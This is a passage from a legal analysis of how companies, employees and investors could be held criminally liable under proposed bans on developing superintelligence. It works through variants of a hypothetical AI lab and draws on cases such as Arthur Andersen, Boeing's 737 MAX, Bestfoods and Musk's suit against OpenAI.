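Organisational intent gives the least certain answer. French would start with the resolution, because the board made it under the company's own rules. Bant would look at what Larkfield did. If the chief executive diverted a single run, that would be evidence of weak controls rather than corporate purpose. But if the lab had spent two years awarding bonuses for progress towards her targets, and nobody had enforced the resolution, a court could reasonably conclude that Larkfield's real policy was to build superintelligence.

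### Variant B: the research lead defies the company

In this variant, the chief executive and the board sincerely oppose superintelligence. The research lead splits a £108 million project into 12 runs of £9 million each and labels them product tests, and nobody above him notices.

An American court could convict Larkfield if he meant partly to benefit it. An English court applying the identification doctrine would acquit. Section 250 would probably not apply either, because he leads only 40 of 2,000 employees, though his share of the computing power might persuade a court that he manages a substantial part of the business. The failure-to-prevent offence suits this case best. The jury would consider whether a reasonable lab's software would have added the 12 runs together, and such software probably would have.

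The research lead's motives matter in America because a company is not normally liable for an agent who acts against it. Lawyers call this the adverse interest exception. In the civil case *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court limited the exception to agents who have totally abandoned the company's interests and act entirely for themselves or someone else.

The federal requirement that the employee intend to benefit the company has much the same effect. A jury should acquit Larkfield if the research lead planned to take the finished model to a competitor, but not if he planned to present it as the lab's greatest achievement and collect a bonus.

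English criminal courts have been less sympathetic to companies whose agents act against them. In *Moore v I. Bresler Ltd* (1944), two officials sold a company's goods in order to defraud it and then filed false tax returns. The High Court held the company guilty of making the returns with intent to deceive, although it was the victim of the underlying fraud. By contrast, in *Bilta v Nazir* (2015), the UK Supreme Court refused to attribute directors' dishonesty to their company when it sued them and they tried to use their own fraud as a defence. The decisions are compatible if attribution depends on why a court needs to know the company's state of mind. *Moore* gives some support to the view that section 250 can make a company guilty of a crime committed against its own interests.

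### When the board finds out

Suppose Larkfield's directors discover the research lead's project on 1 May. In civil law, a company ratifies an agent's unauthorised act if it knows the important facts and accepts the act as its own. Courts then treat the act as if the company had authorised it from the beginning. For example, if the research lead had ordered chips without permission and the board decided to keep them, Larkfield would have to pay for them.

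Criminal courts generally do not backdate guilt in this way, because approving a crime afterwards is different from intending it at the time. But if the runs were still going and the directors let them continue because they now wanted superintelligence, the board would be committing the offence from that day, and Larkfield would be guilty even under the identification doctrine. If the directors let the runs continue only because they expected a profitable product, but knew that superintelligence would result, they would have knowledge but not purpose.

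If the runs had already finished, keeping the model would not be training. It could still be evidence of the company's attitude, as the managers' later behaviour was in *Christy Pontiac*. Selling access to the model might also be a separate crime, because section 9 of ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligence system.

The directors might prefer to report what they had found. Section 23 of the draft would require the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution did not deter people from disclosing "accidental or unintended" events. To qualify, people reporting would have to show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid committing an offence.

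The draft does not specify whose intention determines whether an event counts as unintended. Larkfield's directors did not intend the runs, but the research lead did. If he was senior enough for section 250 to make Larkfield guilty of his offence, a prosecutor could argue that the company had intended them too. The scheme would then exclude an honest board that had discovered a rogue manager, even though this is one of the cases where the government would most want a report. The regulations could solve this by referring to the intention of whoever decides to report.

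### Variant C: nobody wants it

Here everyone at Larkfield wants better products, but their combined work is leading to superintelligence, as in the earlier example of the three teams. Nobody has the forbidden purpose, so there is no such purpose to attribute to Larkfield and no base offence. Aggregation and organisational intent would normally establish only that Larkfield foresaw where the work was leading, so a court would probably acquit it.

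In the United States, this result can depend on one engineer's motives. An engineer might work out in May where the project is heading. If she carries on reluctantly because she needs the job, she has knowledge but not purpose. If she is delighted and carries on partly to bring about superintelligence, she has both. She is still doing her job and probably still means to benefit Larkfield, so a jury could convict the company. Variant C would then have become a version of variant B, even though the work was the same.

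This seems a poor basis for deciding whether a company has committed a crime. It is a reason for any ban to include a duty to take precautions, like the one in section 13 of ControlAI's draft, which would apply regardless of how the engineer felt about her work.

### Variant D: the board changes its mind

In January, Larkfield's directors vote four to three to build superintelligence. Training starts on 1 March under the chief executive, who supports the plan. On 1 June one director changes sides, and the board orders the team to turn the model into a coding product. The engineers need until 20 June to change the training targets.

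A court can convict Larkfield for the first three months under any of the approaches, although collective knowledge is unnecessary. The board is the company's directing mind, and a majority vote is a decision of the board, so the three dissenters' wishes do not matter. The chief executive's guilt is enough for respondeat superior and section 250. French would also regard the vote as the company's own decision. Procedures for preventing the offence would hardly be a defence when the board had ordered it.

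To work out when Larkfield was guilty, a court would apply the principle that the act and the guilty state of mind must coincide. The leading English example is *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), in which a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, possibly by accident, and then refused to move it. He argued that he had no guilty intention when he drove onto the foot and performed no act afterwards. The court decided that leaving the car there was a continuing act, so he was guilty once he formed the intention.

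A training run is also a continuing act. If Larkfield had started the run to make a coding product, and the board had voted in May to continue it in order to create superintelligence, the offence would have begun in May. In variant D the purpose came first. The directors voted in January, and the act and the purpose coincided from 1 March, when training began. The directors' agreement in January might be a conspiracy, though, and under ControlAI's broader wording, buying chips in February might already be an activity designed to develop superintelligence.

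The board's reversal on 1 June would not undo an offence Larkfield had already committed, though it might reduce the sentence. Between 1 and 20 June the old training targets were still in use, but the board no longer wanted what they were meant to produce. Larkfield should not be guilty for those days if the engineers were working in good faith to change the targets. If the chief executive was delaying the change because she still wanted superintelligence, the facts would resemble variant A.

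The dates could affect the fine. Under section 10 of ControlAI's draft, someone who continues a prohibited activity commits a new offence each day, and under section 17 the court can add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover. If Larkfield's turnover was £730 million a year, or £2 million a day, the daily fines for the 92 days from 1 March to 31 May could add up to £9.2 million to a main fine of up to £73 million.

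People may also leave between the decision and the act. Suppose the chief executive had designed the plan alone, without the January vote, and resigned in February, and her successor then started the run believing it was for a product. Respondeat superior would probably fail because the first chief executive had the purpose but the second directed the training, unless the first had knowingly set her successor up to carry out the plan. However, if the budgets, targets and bonuses were still directed at superintelligence, a court that accepted organisational intent could find that Larkfield had kept its purpose.

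The table gives the results for the offence that requires purpose. It lists the two British rules separately because their results differ in variant A.

| | A: chief executive defies the board | B: research lead defies the company | C: nobody wants it | D: board votes for it, then reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Guilty if she meant partly to benefit Larkfield | Guilty if he meant partly to benefit Larkfield | Not guilty | Guilty from 1 March until the reversal |
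| Collective knowledge | Unnecessary, since she has the whole mental element | Unnecessary, since he has the whole mental element | May prove knowledge, but not purpose | Unnecessary |
| Identification doctrine | Probably not guilty, since she could not approve the run alone | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty until the reversal |
| Senior manager rule | Guilty | Probably not guilty, unless he manages a substantial part of the business | Not guilty | Guilty until the reversal |
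| Failure to prevent | Guilty unless Larkfield proves reasonable procedures | Probably guilty, since nothing added the runs together | Not guilty, since there is no base offence | Guilty, with little prospect of a defence |
| Organisational intent | Uncertain; depends on whether Larkfield enforced the resolution | Not guilty, unless Larkfield encouraged or adopted the project | Probably not guilty | Guilty while the plan was in force |

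Some of these answers would change if the offence required only recklessness. In variant A, the directors who approved a £150 million run without checking its targets might have been reckless themselves, so Larkfield could be convicted even under the identification doctrine. In variant C, a manager who ignored an obvious risk could be guilty, and the manager's offence would also serve as the base offence for failure to prevent.

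### Which employee did it? The Arthur Andersen jury

The table assumes the jury knows who wanted what. In a real trial, some jurors might believe the chief executive had the forbidden purpose, while others suspect the research lead. Jurors in Houston disagreed in this way in June 2002, at the trial of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

Andersen audited Enron, an energy trading company that collapsed in 2001. As Enron's accounts came under scrutiny, Andersen's staff began destroying documents about the company. On 25 October the Houston office shredded 2,380 pounds, according to Landsman's *Death of an Accountant* (2003). Before that week it had never shredded more than 900 pounds in a day. But Andersen's people did not all want the same thing. A reminder about the firm's document policy so surprised managers in the Portland office that they told their staff to keep everything.

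Prosecutors charged the firm with corruptly persuading its employees to withhold, alter or destroy documents to keep those documents from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. David Duncan, who led the team auditing Enron, pleaded guilty and testified for the government. Even so, the jurors split six to six on their first vote and later reported they were deadlocked.

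The jurors then asked the judge, Melinda Harmon, whether they all had to believe that the same Andersen agent had acted with corrupt intent, or whether one juror could believe it was agent A and another agent B. Andersen's lawyers argued that if the jurors could not agree on who was guilty, that was itself a reasonable doubt. Harmon found no earlier case directly on the point, which she called "terrifying to a district judge", according to Fox News. She told the jurors that they did not have to agree. Andrew Weissmann, the lead prosecutor, was "very gratified". He later argued that American corporate criminal liability was too broad.

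Harmon's answer would sometimes allow a jury to convict a company when it could not convict anyone who worked there. Suppose four jurors are sure that Larkfield's chief executive was guilty, four are sure about the research lead, and four are sure about the head of infrastructure. If each were tried separately, eight jurors would vote to acquit, but all twelve could vote to convict Larkfield. This differs from collective intent because each juror has found one person with the entire guilty state of mind.

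The Supreme Court had explained in *Richardson v. United States* (1999) that jurors must agree on each element of a crime, but not on the means of committing it. If a robbery requires a threat of force, for example, jurors can convict even if some think the robber used a knife and others a gun. Harmon in effect treated the guilty employee's identity as a means. That is reasonable if several people took part in the same act and the jurors disagree only about which of them had the guilty mind. It is harder to defend when the suspects did different things, because the jurors may then disagree about what crime the company committed.

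The jury convicted Andersen the next day. Jurors then said they had all agreed on one employee after all, so Harmon's answer may not have been crucial, as Cohen pointed out in *Verdict A Double-Blow To Andersen*. PBS (2002) reported that all twelve confirmed the agreement without naming the employee. According to Landsman, who relied on the *Houston Chronicle*'s account of the deliberations, the employee was Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer. Duncan had written in a memo that he had warned Enron its description of some losses was misleading. Temple had advised him to delete the word "misleading" and any sign that Andersen's lawyers had seen the memo.

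Temple was a fairly junior partner, so the choice of attribution rule could have mattered a lot. In England, she would almost certainly not have counted as a company's directing mind, and she might well not count as a senior manager under section 250. Duncan's seniority is less clear, but the jurors did not base their verdict on him, even though he had confessed.

Harmon's answer is not among Andersen's grounds of appeal listed in *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (Higginbotham, 2004), the Fifth Circuit opinion that upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 (SCOTUSblog, *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*), but for a different reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains that the offence applied only to people conscious of doing wrong, and the jury instructions had not required jurors to find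 this. The appeals therefore left open whether jurors must agree on which employee was guilty. Duncan later withdrew his guilty plea.

### Boeing and the acquitted pilot

The government identified the Boeing employees it considered guilty, and the company accepted responsibility for what they had done. A jury then acquitted the only one who stood trial.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. According to Boeing's 2021 deferred prosecution agreement, two of the company's technical pilots used misleading statements, half-truths and omissions about MCAS to deceive the Federal Aviation Administration group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

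In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The company admitted that it was responsible under American law for its employees' acts. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equaled the amount Boeing had saved, by its own estimate, because pilots did not need training in a full flight simulator. That saving helps explain how the deception could have been intended to benefit the company.

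According to the agreement, few people took part in the misconduct, senior management did not facilitate it, and other employees told different FAA officials about MCAS's expanded role. An American court could still convict Boeing if either pilot had committed the crime. A court looking for organisational intent would have found it harder to conclude that Boeing was trying to deceive the FAA, because some of its employees were telling the agency the truth.

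The government nevertheless increased the score used to calculate the fine because someone among Boeing's "substantial authority personnel" had taken part in the offence, condoned it or been wilfully ignorant of it. This is consistent with the finding about senior management because, under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, the term can include people outside management who exercise substantial discretion on the company's behalf. A technical pilot might have had such discretion in dealing with a regulator without being senior enough for section 250.

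One of the two pilots was Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot. In 2016 he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Because a false statement made unknowingly is not fraud, prosecutors accused him of hiding the change to MCAS from the FAA after he had learned of it. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that the government was making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud. Prosecutors never charged the other pilot.

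Boeing's admission still stood after Forkner's acquittal. The acquittal meant only that prosecutors had not proved those charges against him beyond a reasonable doubt, and Boeing faced a different charge that also involved the other pilot. Boeing had promised not to dispute the agreed facts if the case against it went ahead. It pleaded not guilty in January 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, but it had already given up its best opportunity to argue that no employee was guilty.

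The same could happen to an AI lab. To avoid the risk of a trial, the lab might settle and admit that a researcher had been trying to build superintelligence, and a jury might then acquit the researcher. The admission would show that the lab was willing to accept blame, but it would be much weaker evidence of what the researcher had intended.

Boeing's own case continued for years. In May 2024 the Department of Justice found that the company had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The two sides negotiated a guilty plea, but a judge rejected it in December. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed that May, Boeing again accepted responsibility for its employees' acts and admitted that the agreed facts amounted to a crime. It agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty, pay the victims' families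 $444.5 million, and invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety.

The 2025 agreement places more of the fault on Boeing itself. The 2021 agreement stressed that the misconduct was not widespread, while the later one states that Boeing's anti-fraud controls were inadequate at the time of the offence. But the charge was still based on what Boeing's employees had done.

Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said he had no authority to reject the government's decision, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge, partly because it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).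 By 1 September payments from the new fund were about to begin (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Each victim's estate is due an equal share, about $1.28 million.

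## Whether investors' aims count

By default, an investor's desire for superintelligence does not affect whether the lab is guilty, even if the investor wants it more than anyone who works there. Respondeat superior attributes the intent of employees and other agents to the company. A shareholder is neither, because an agent acts on the company's behalf and under its control, and a shareholder takes no orders from it. The identification doctrine and the senior manager rule also leave shareholders out, because they cover people who run the business. If a fund that owned 20 per cent of Larkfield hoped for superintelligence, but everyone working at Larkfield only wanted better products, Larkfield would have no forbidden purpose.

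English law makes an exception when the shareholders are unanimous. In *Meridian*, Lord Hoffmann included among the basic rules of attribution that a decision by all the shareholders of a solvent company is the company's decision. This hardly matters for a company with thousands of investors, but it could matter for a lab with one owner, whose formal decision that the lab will build superintelligence would also be the lab's decision.

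An investor's aim usually bears on the investor's own guilt rather than the lab's, and a prosecutor has to show that the investor did more than hope the lab would build superintelligence.

### Running a company and running its plant

In 1965 CPC International set up a wholly owned subsidiary to buy a chemical business near Muskegon, Michigan. The plant kept polluting, and state officials later found thousands of drums of waste there, some exploding. The federal government sued CPC under a 1980 law that makes anyone who "operates" a polluting facility pay to clean it up. The trial judge held CPC liable, largely because it had chosen the subsidiary's board and put its own officials in senior jobs there.

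The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Justice Souter wrote that a parent company answers for its subsidiary's acts only if a court can "pierce the corporate veil", or disregard the separation between the two companies, most notably because the owner has used it for fraud. But a parent always answers for its own acts, so CPC would be liable if it had operated the plant, not just the subsidiary. Monitoring performance, supervising budgets and setting general policies were normal for an investor. The justices sent the case back for a closer look at the role of G.R.D. Williams, who worked only for CPC but had issued instructions about the subsidiary's dealings with environmental regulators.

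By analogy with *Bestfoods*, a fund that reviews Larkfield's budget and complains about slow progress is behaving like an investor. If the fund sends its own scientist to set the targets for a training run, it is helping to direct the run. The scientist's purpose could then count as the fund's, since the scientist is its employee. It could also count as Larkfield's if Larkfield had given the scientist authority over the run, because a person can be an agent of two companies at once. *Bestfoods* supports only part of this argument, because it was a civil case about who had operated a plant, and the government did not need to prove anyone's intent.

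### Directors whom investors choose or instruct

Investors often negotiate the right to appoint a director, known as a nominee. Souter noted that courts presume that people who hold posts at both a parent and a subsidiary are wearing their "subsidiary hats" when they act for the subsidiary. The presumption weakens as their conduct becomes less normal and is weakest when they plainly sacrifice the subsidiary's interests to the parent's.

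The Privy Council took a similar view in *Kuwait Asia Bank v National Mutual Life Nominees* (1991). A bank with a 40 per cent stake in a New Zealand finance company had put two of its employees on the company's five-member board. The bank was not responsible for their alleged negligence as directors, because in that role they served the company and had to put its interests before the bank's wishes.

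A nominee's vote still counts as much as any other director's. In variant D, Larkfield's board voted four to three for superintelligence. Even if the deciding vote had come from a fund's nominee acting on the fund's orders, the decision would be Larkfield's. If the nominee had been one of the three who lost, the fund's aim would not have become Larkfield's.

Some investors control a board without sitting on it. The Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as someone whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that the directors need not be puppets and that the influence need not extend to all the company's business. But under *Ultraframe v Fielding* (2005), a lender can protect its own interests without necessarily becoming a shadow director. An investor who refuses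 further money until Larkfield cuts its costs is therefore probably not a shadow director. An investor probably is one if it regularly tells the board what to train and the board regularly obeys.

An investor's purpose does not become the company's just because the investor is a shadow director. That status could help a prosecutor who relies on the senior manager rule, but the prosecutor would need to identify a particular partner at the fund and show that the partner committed the offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority at Larkfield.

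ControlAI's draft bill mentions shadow directors only in its sentencing rules, under which a court must consider whether the offender had senior decision-making authority. The bill also cites the wrong section of the Companies Act for the definition of "shadow director", which is in section 251.

### Paying for somebody else's crime

An investor who never directs the work might still be guilty of aiding it. American federal law punishes someone who aids a crime as if they had committed it. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an aider must participate in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling through them. The justices unanimously held that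 these allegations did not amount to aiding the dealers' crimes.

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive tells a fund that the next training run is meant to produce superintelligence. The fund invests £200 million because it expects the resulting coding product to sell well whether or not superintelligence follows. The fund knows about the crime and makes it easier, but doesn't want it. *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) leaves some doubt about this case. The Supreme Court held that people who actively take part in a crime with full knowledge of it normally intend it, but did not decide whether the same is true of people who help only incidentally, such as a shopkeeper who knows what a customer will do with a gun and doesn't care.

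The case against the fund would be stronger if its profit forecast depended on superintelligence, because it would then want the crime to succeed as a means to profit. The case would also be stronger if the fund encouraged the crime. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a drug company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than a lawful practice could use, and had pressed him to buy in bulk. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy because the jury could infer that it had joined the doctor's scheme. A fund that offered Larkfield better terms for attempting a prohibited run would be in a similar position.

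English law is harsher on an indifferent investor. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load of coal was over the legal limit, but still issued the ticket that let him leave. The Board was guilty of aiding the offence. Mr Justice Devlin remarked that someone who deliberately sells a gun for a murder can be an aider even if he is interested only in the money. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *R v Jogee* (2016) that an aider must intend to assist the crime, and that foreseeing the crime is only evidence of that intent. The Serious Crime Act 2007 also covers some people who help someone they believe will commit an offence.

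The fund's best defence in England would be that it had bought part of a business. Money in a company's general account pays for rent, salaries and lawful products as well as for any crime. An investor can know that a lab may break the law without intending to help it do so. The defence would be far weaker if the investment agreement reserved the £200 million for the prohibited run.

### What Microsoft knew and what it could direct

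Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI raised a civil version of this problem. Musk had donated about $38 million to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, and alleged that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. He also alleged that Microsoft had aided the betrayal by investing.

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the aiding claim to go to trial. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives her reasons. California civil law requires an aider to know about the specific wrong and give substantial assistance, but does not separately require intent. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had assured it in their contracts that the deals would breach no obligation to anyone else. But Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered in a 2018 email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial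 plans, and doubted that they had meant to fund "a closed, for profit thing". The judge thought a jury could infer knowledge from this and other evidence. In a federal criminal case, a prosecutor with the same evidence would still have to prove that Microsoft wanted the wrong to happen.

Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft does not show when an investor who knows what a lab is doing becomes its accomplice. By April the aiding claim was the only one left against Microsoft (OpenAI 2026, court filing). On 18 May, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they never considered whether Microsoft had aided anything (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). They had to answer only two of the eight questions on their form (MLex, *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court*, 2026). Their verdict was advisory,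 but the court dismissed the claim against Microsoft too (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk promised to appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had meanwhile investigated Microsoft's power over OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was for years its exclusive supplier of computing power. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), this gave Microsoft "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy from 2019, but not control. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director under the agreements then in force, and OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. OpenAI gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing Altman's removal in November 2023. Microsoft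 then helped him return by offering jobs to him and his staff, but the CMA considered it influential in those events rather than the driver of them.

OpenAI has since restructured. By May 2026 Microsoft owned 27 per cent of it and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation 26 per cent, but the Foundation had the special governance rights, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. The Foundation therefore had formal control despite its smaller stake. Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team in November 2025. That team's purpose could count as Microsoft's, but Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would not by itself make it OpenAI's purpose.

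### Section 38 of the draft bill

ControlAI's draft uses language close to the CMA's. Under section 38(2), anyone who "directs, controls or materially influences" activities in the United Kingdom counts as engaging in them there. A court may consider funding, computing power and technical objectives, as well as who can authorise or end a project and who allocates staff.

A court could read this section in two ways. Its heading, "Territorial application", suggests that it determines only where an offence took place, so that a foreign company directing work in London could not claim to have acted elsewhere. But the section applies "for the purposes of this Act", and the main offence consists of engaging in certain activities, so a court could also read it more widely to mean that an influential investor has itself engaged in the prohibited activities. English judges tend to resolve real doubts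 about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, so they might prefer the narrower reading, but Parliament should make clear which one it intends.

Even the wider reading would establish only the act, so a prosecutor would still have to prove the investor's own purpose or recklessness. Proving that would not make the lab guilty. The CMA's finding also would not settle whether Microsoft had engaged in OpenAI's training. Merger law concerns the ability to influence a company's policy, mainly its market behaviour, while section 38 appears to require actual influence over how somebody carries out a particular activity.

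A venture fund could easily have that influence. If it releases money to Larkfield only when the models reach agreed capability scores, it is helping to set technical objectives. A fund that invested once and reads the quarterly reports is a harder case, because section 38 allows a court to consider funding but does not make it sufficient. Section 22 treats an individual who is even partly responsible for another's offence as having committed it, so it would apply to the fund's partners but not to the fund. A partner who had proposed the capability scores would run a real risk of liability.

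A cloud provider that must approve every large training run can stop projects and controls the chips. But it might check only that chips are available and the customer has paid. It would then influence the training without wanting superintelligence, so its greater legal risk would be the recklessness offence. If section 38 makes the training the provider's own activity, the draft's presumption of a substantial risk could apply to the provider too. The manager who approved the run could face a charge under section 22.

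The provider would also find it hard to stay ignorant. Under section 12, the Home Secretary could require large suppliers of computing power to record who their customers are, how much each one uses and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. Every supplier would have to report any customer it knew or suspected was using its chips for an offence. If it reported a suspicion and kept the chips running without the government's agreement, the report would be evidence against it.

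A passive index fund buys shares in every company on a list, usually from other investors, so Larkfield would not usually receive the money. Holding the shares would not influence any training run, and it would be far-fetched to call the fund's manager partly responsible for one. But if a very large index fund cast the deciding votes for directors who had campaigned to build superintelligence, a prosecutor would at least have an argument that the manager was partly responsible. Index funds may soon own shares in a leading lab, since in May 2026 OpenAI was preparing for a public listing.

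This applies only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. A London fund that backed a lab working entirely in Texas would probably fall outside the draft, unless a court treated the fund's own decisions as a substantial part of the organisational steps.

### SoftBank's founder and his goal

Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that he was born to realise artificial superintelligence, by which he meant AI ten thousand times as intelligent as humans. A prosecutor would find his aim easier to prove than most investors' aims. But his aim might not match the draft bill's definition, which does not mention intelligence.

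Son's power over OpenAI is much more limited than his ambition. SoftBank owned about 11 per cent of the company by the end of 2025. It also helps fund Stargate, a company that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. When the partners announced Stargate in January 2025, they made Son its chairman and SoftBank responsible for its finances, but they made OpenAI responsible for its operations. On the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, OpenAI is therefore the operator, even though SoftBank is helping to build the infrastructure.

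SoftBank has used its money to pressure OpenAI. When it agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, it reserved the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The condition was a powerful incentive, but it concerned OpenAI's legal form rather than the models it trained. A similar condition tied to a model's abilities would be much better evidence that SoftBank was directing the research.

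SoftBank has more control over Arm, a chip designer based in Cambridge, England, than over OpenAI. It owned roughly 90 per cent of Arm in 2025. If Son instructed Arm's engineers to design a chip for building superintelligence, he could be facilitating superintelligence under ControlAI's main offence, since he would have the aim and the power to direct the work, which would take place in Britain. SoftBank could therefore be more legally exposed through Arm, which builds no frontier models, than through its stake in OpenAI.

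### Does capital set a company's aim?

Looking only at what investors can direct may understate their power. Frontier models are so expensive that a lab has to keep raising money for the next one. The CMA recognised that a company can depend so heavily on an investor's money that the investor can influence or even control its policy without any formal rights. If the only people willing to fund labs want superintelligence, labs that pursue something else will run out of money, and the surviving labs will be working towards it whatever their staff would prefer.

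OpenAI's history partly supports this argument. In 2017 its founders worried that building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most tasks, would need more capital than donations could provide. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July. The need for capital clearly changed OpenAI's structure. It is much less clear that it changed the goal, which the founders had held since 2015, before those investors arrived.

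Treating investors' aims as the lab's would also make every shareholder's motive relevant. Larkfield's shareholders might include a billionaire who wants superintelligence built, a pension fund whose managers have never thought about it, and a campaigner who bought ten shares to oppose it at the annual meeting. Company law has no rule for deciding whose aim should count. If the largest shareholder's aim counted, Larkfield could acquire a criminal purpose because the billionaire bought more shares, even if nobody at the lab did anything differently. Counting only investors with real control would avoid this, but the rules on agents, directors and senior managers already cover many of those investors.

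A court could account for investors' influence by examining the terms on which a lab accepts money. If Larkfield's executives promise superintelligence to raise funds, or its board signs a contract that rewards progress towards it, those are Larkfield's own statements and decisions, and a prosecutor can use them to prove its purpose. An investor's private hope should not count against Larkfield if no contract reflects it and nobody at the lab knows about it. Larkfield would come close to confessing to fraud if it argued that it promised superintelligence only to attract investors and never meant to build it.

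## Prosecuting the company, individuals or both

Even when the attribution rules allow a prosecutor to convict a lab, doing so may not be a good idea. A prosecutor with strong evidence against Larkfield's chief executive could charge only her and leave the company to a regulator, or accept a guilty plea from the company and never charge her. ControlAI's draft and the Sanders–Casar bill both set penalties for companies and individuals, so the prosecutor would often have this choice.

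### Why charge the company?

Imprisoning the people responsible may not stop the project. If Larkfield's research lead went to prison, his deputy could restart the training run from the last saved copy the same afternoon. Anyone with suitable chips can run a model if they have its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. The company would still own the weights and the training code, so an executive would have no right to surrender them personally.

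Charging the company also helps when responsibility is spread across employees. The jury in *Bank of New England* acquitted both head tellers but convicted the bank. In the three-team example, perhaps no employee committed an offence, but the lab could still be guilty of failing to take required precautions.

The Department of Justice tells its prosecutors that when they charge one company over a practice common in its industry, other companies are likely to fix the same problem immediately. This effect could be strong among frontier labs, since there are few of them and they watch one another closely.

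These are good reasons for having legal power over the company, but the government doesn't always need a conviction to get it. A conviction mainly adds blame and the power to punish. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, used a civil settlement to make the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.

### The penalties in the two bills

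| | ControlAI's draft UK bill | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Up to life imprisonment | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Companies | A fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines if the offence continues | A "corporate death penalty" |
| Models and equipment | The court must order forfeiture and, normally, destruction | A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence |

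The American column follows Sanders and Casar's early summary, which compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti, reporting on the bill as introduced, writes that the 20-year maximum applies only in some cases.

A rich lab might treat the British fine as a business cost. Suppose its turnover is £10 billion a year and it thinks superintelligence would be worth £1 trillion. The main fine could not exceed £1 billion, and a full year of daily fines would add at most £500 million. Even if the lab were certain to pay the maximum, it would profit on average, before research costs, if its chance of success was above 0.15 per cent. The fine would be an even weaker deterrent for a start-up with £1 billion from investors and no turnover, since it could not exceed £18 million.

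Forfeiture is a better deterrent because it takes away what the lab was trying to gain. Section 17 of ControlAI's draft covers anything relevant to the offence among the lab's weights, partly trained models, datasets, specialised code, chips and research records, including every copy. The court must order their destruction unless it needs to keep some of them for evidence or investigation. But forfeiture comes only after a conviction, by which time the lab may have sold the model or lost control of it.

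The forfeiture clause applies whether the court convicts an individual or a company. Read literally, it would let a court that had convicted only Larkfield's chief executive order the destruction of Larkfield's weights. This weakens the argument that prosecutors must convict the company to have the weights destroyed. But Larkfield would lose its most valuable property without having been tried, and it could object that this violated its property rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. A cloud company that had innocently rented Larkfield the chips would have an even stronger objection, since the draft has no exception for innocent owners. Parliament should add one, at least for ordinary chips, which are no more dangerous than any others once the model has been erased.

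### What a "corporate death penalty" could mean

The sponsors' summary does not define this phrase, which has no settled legal meaning. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, took it to mean legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described it as losing the right to do business.

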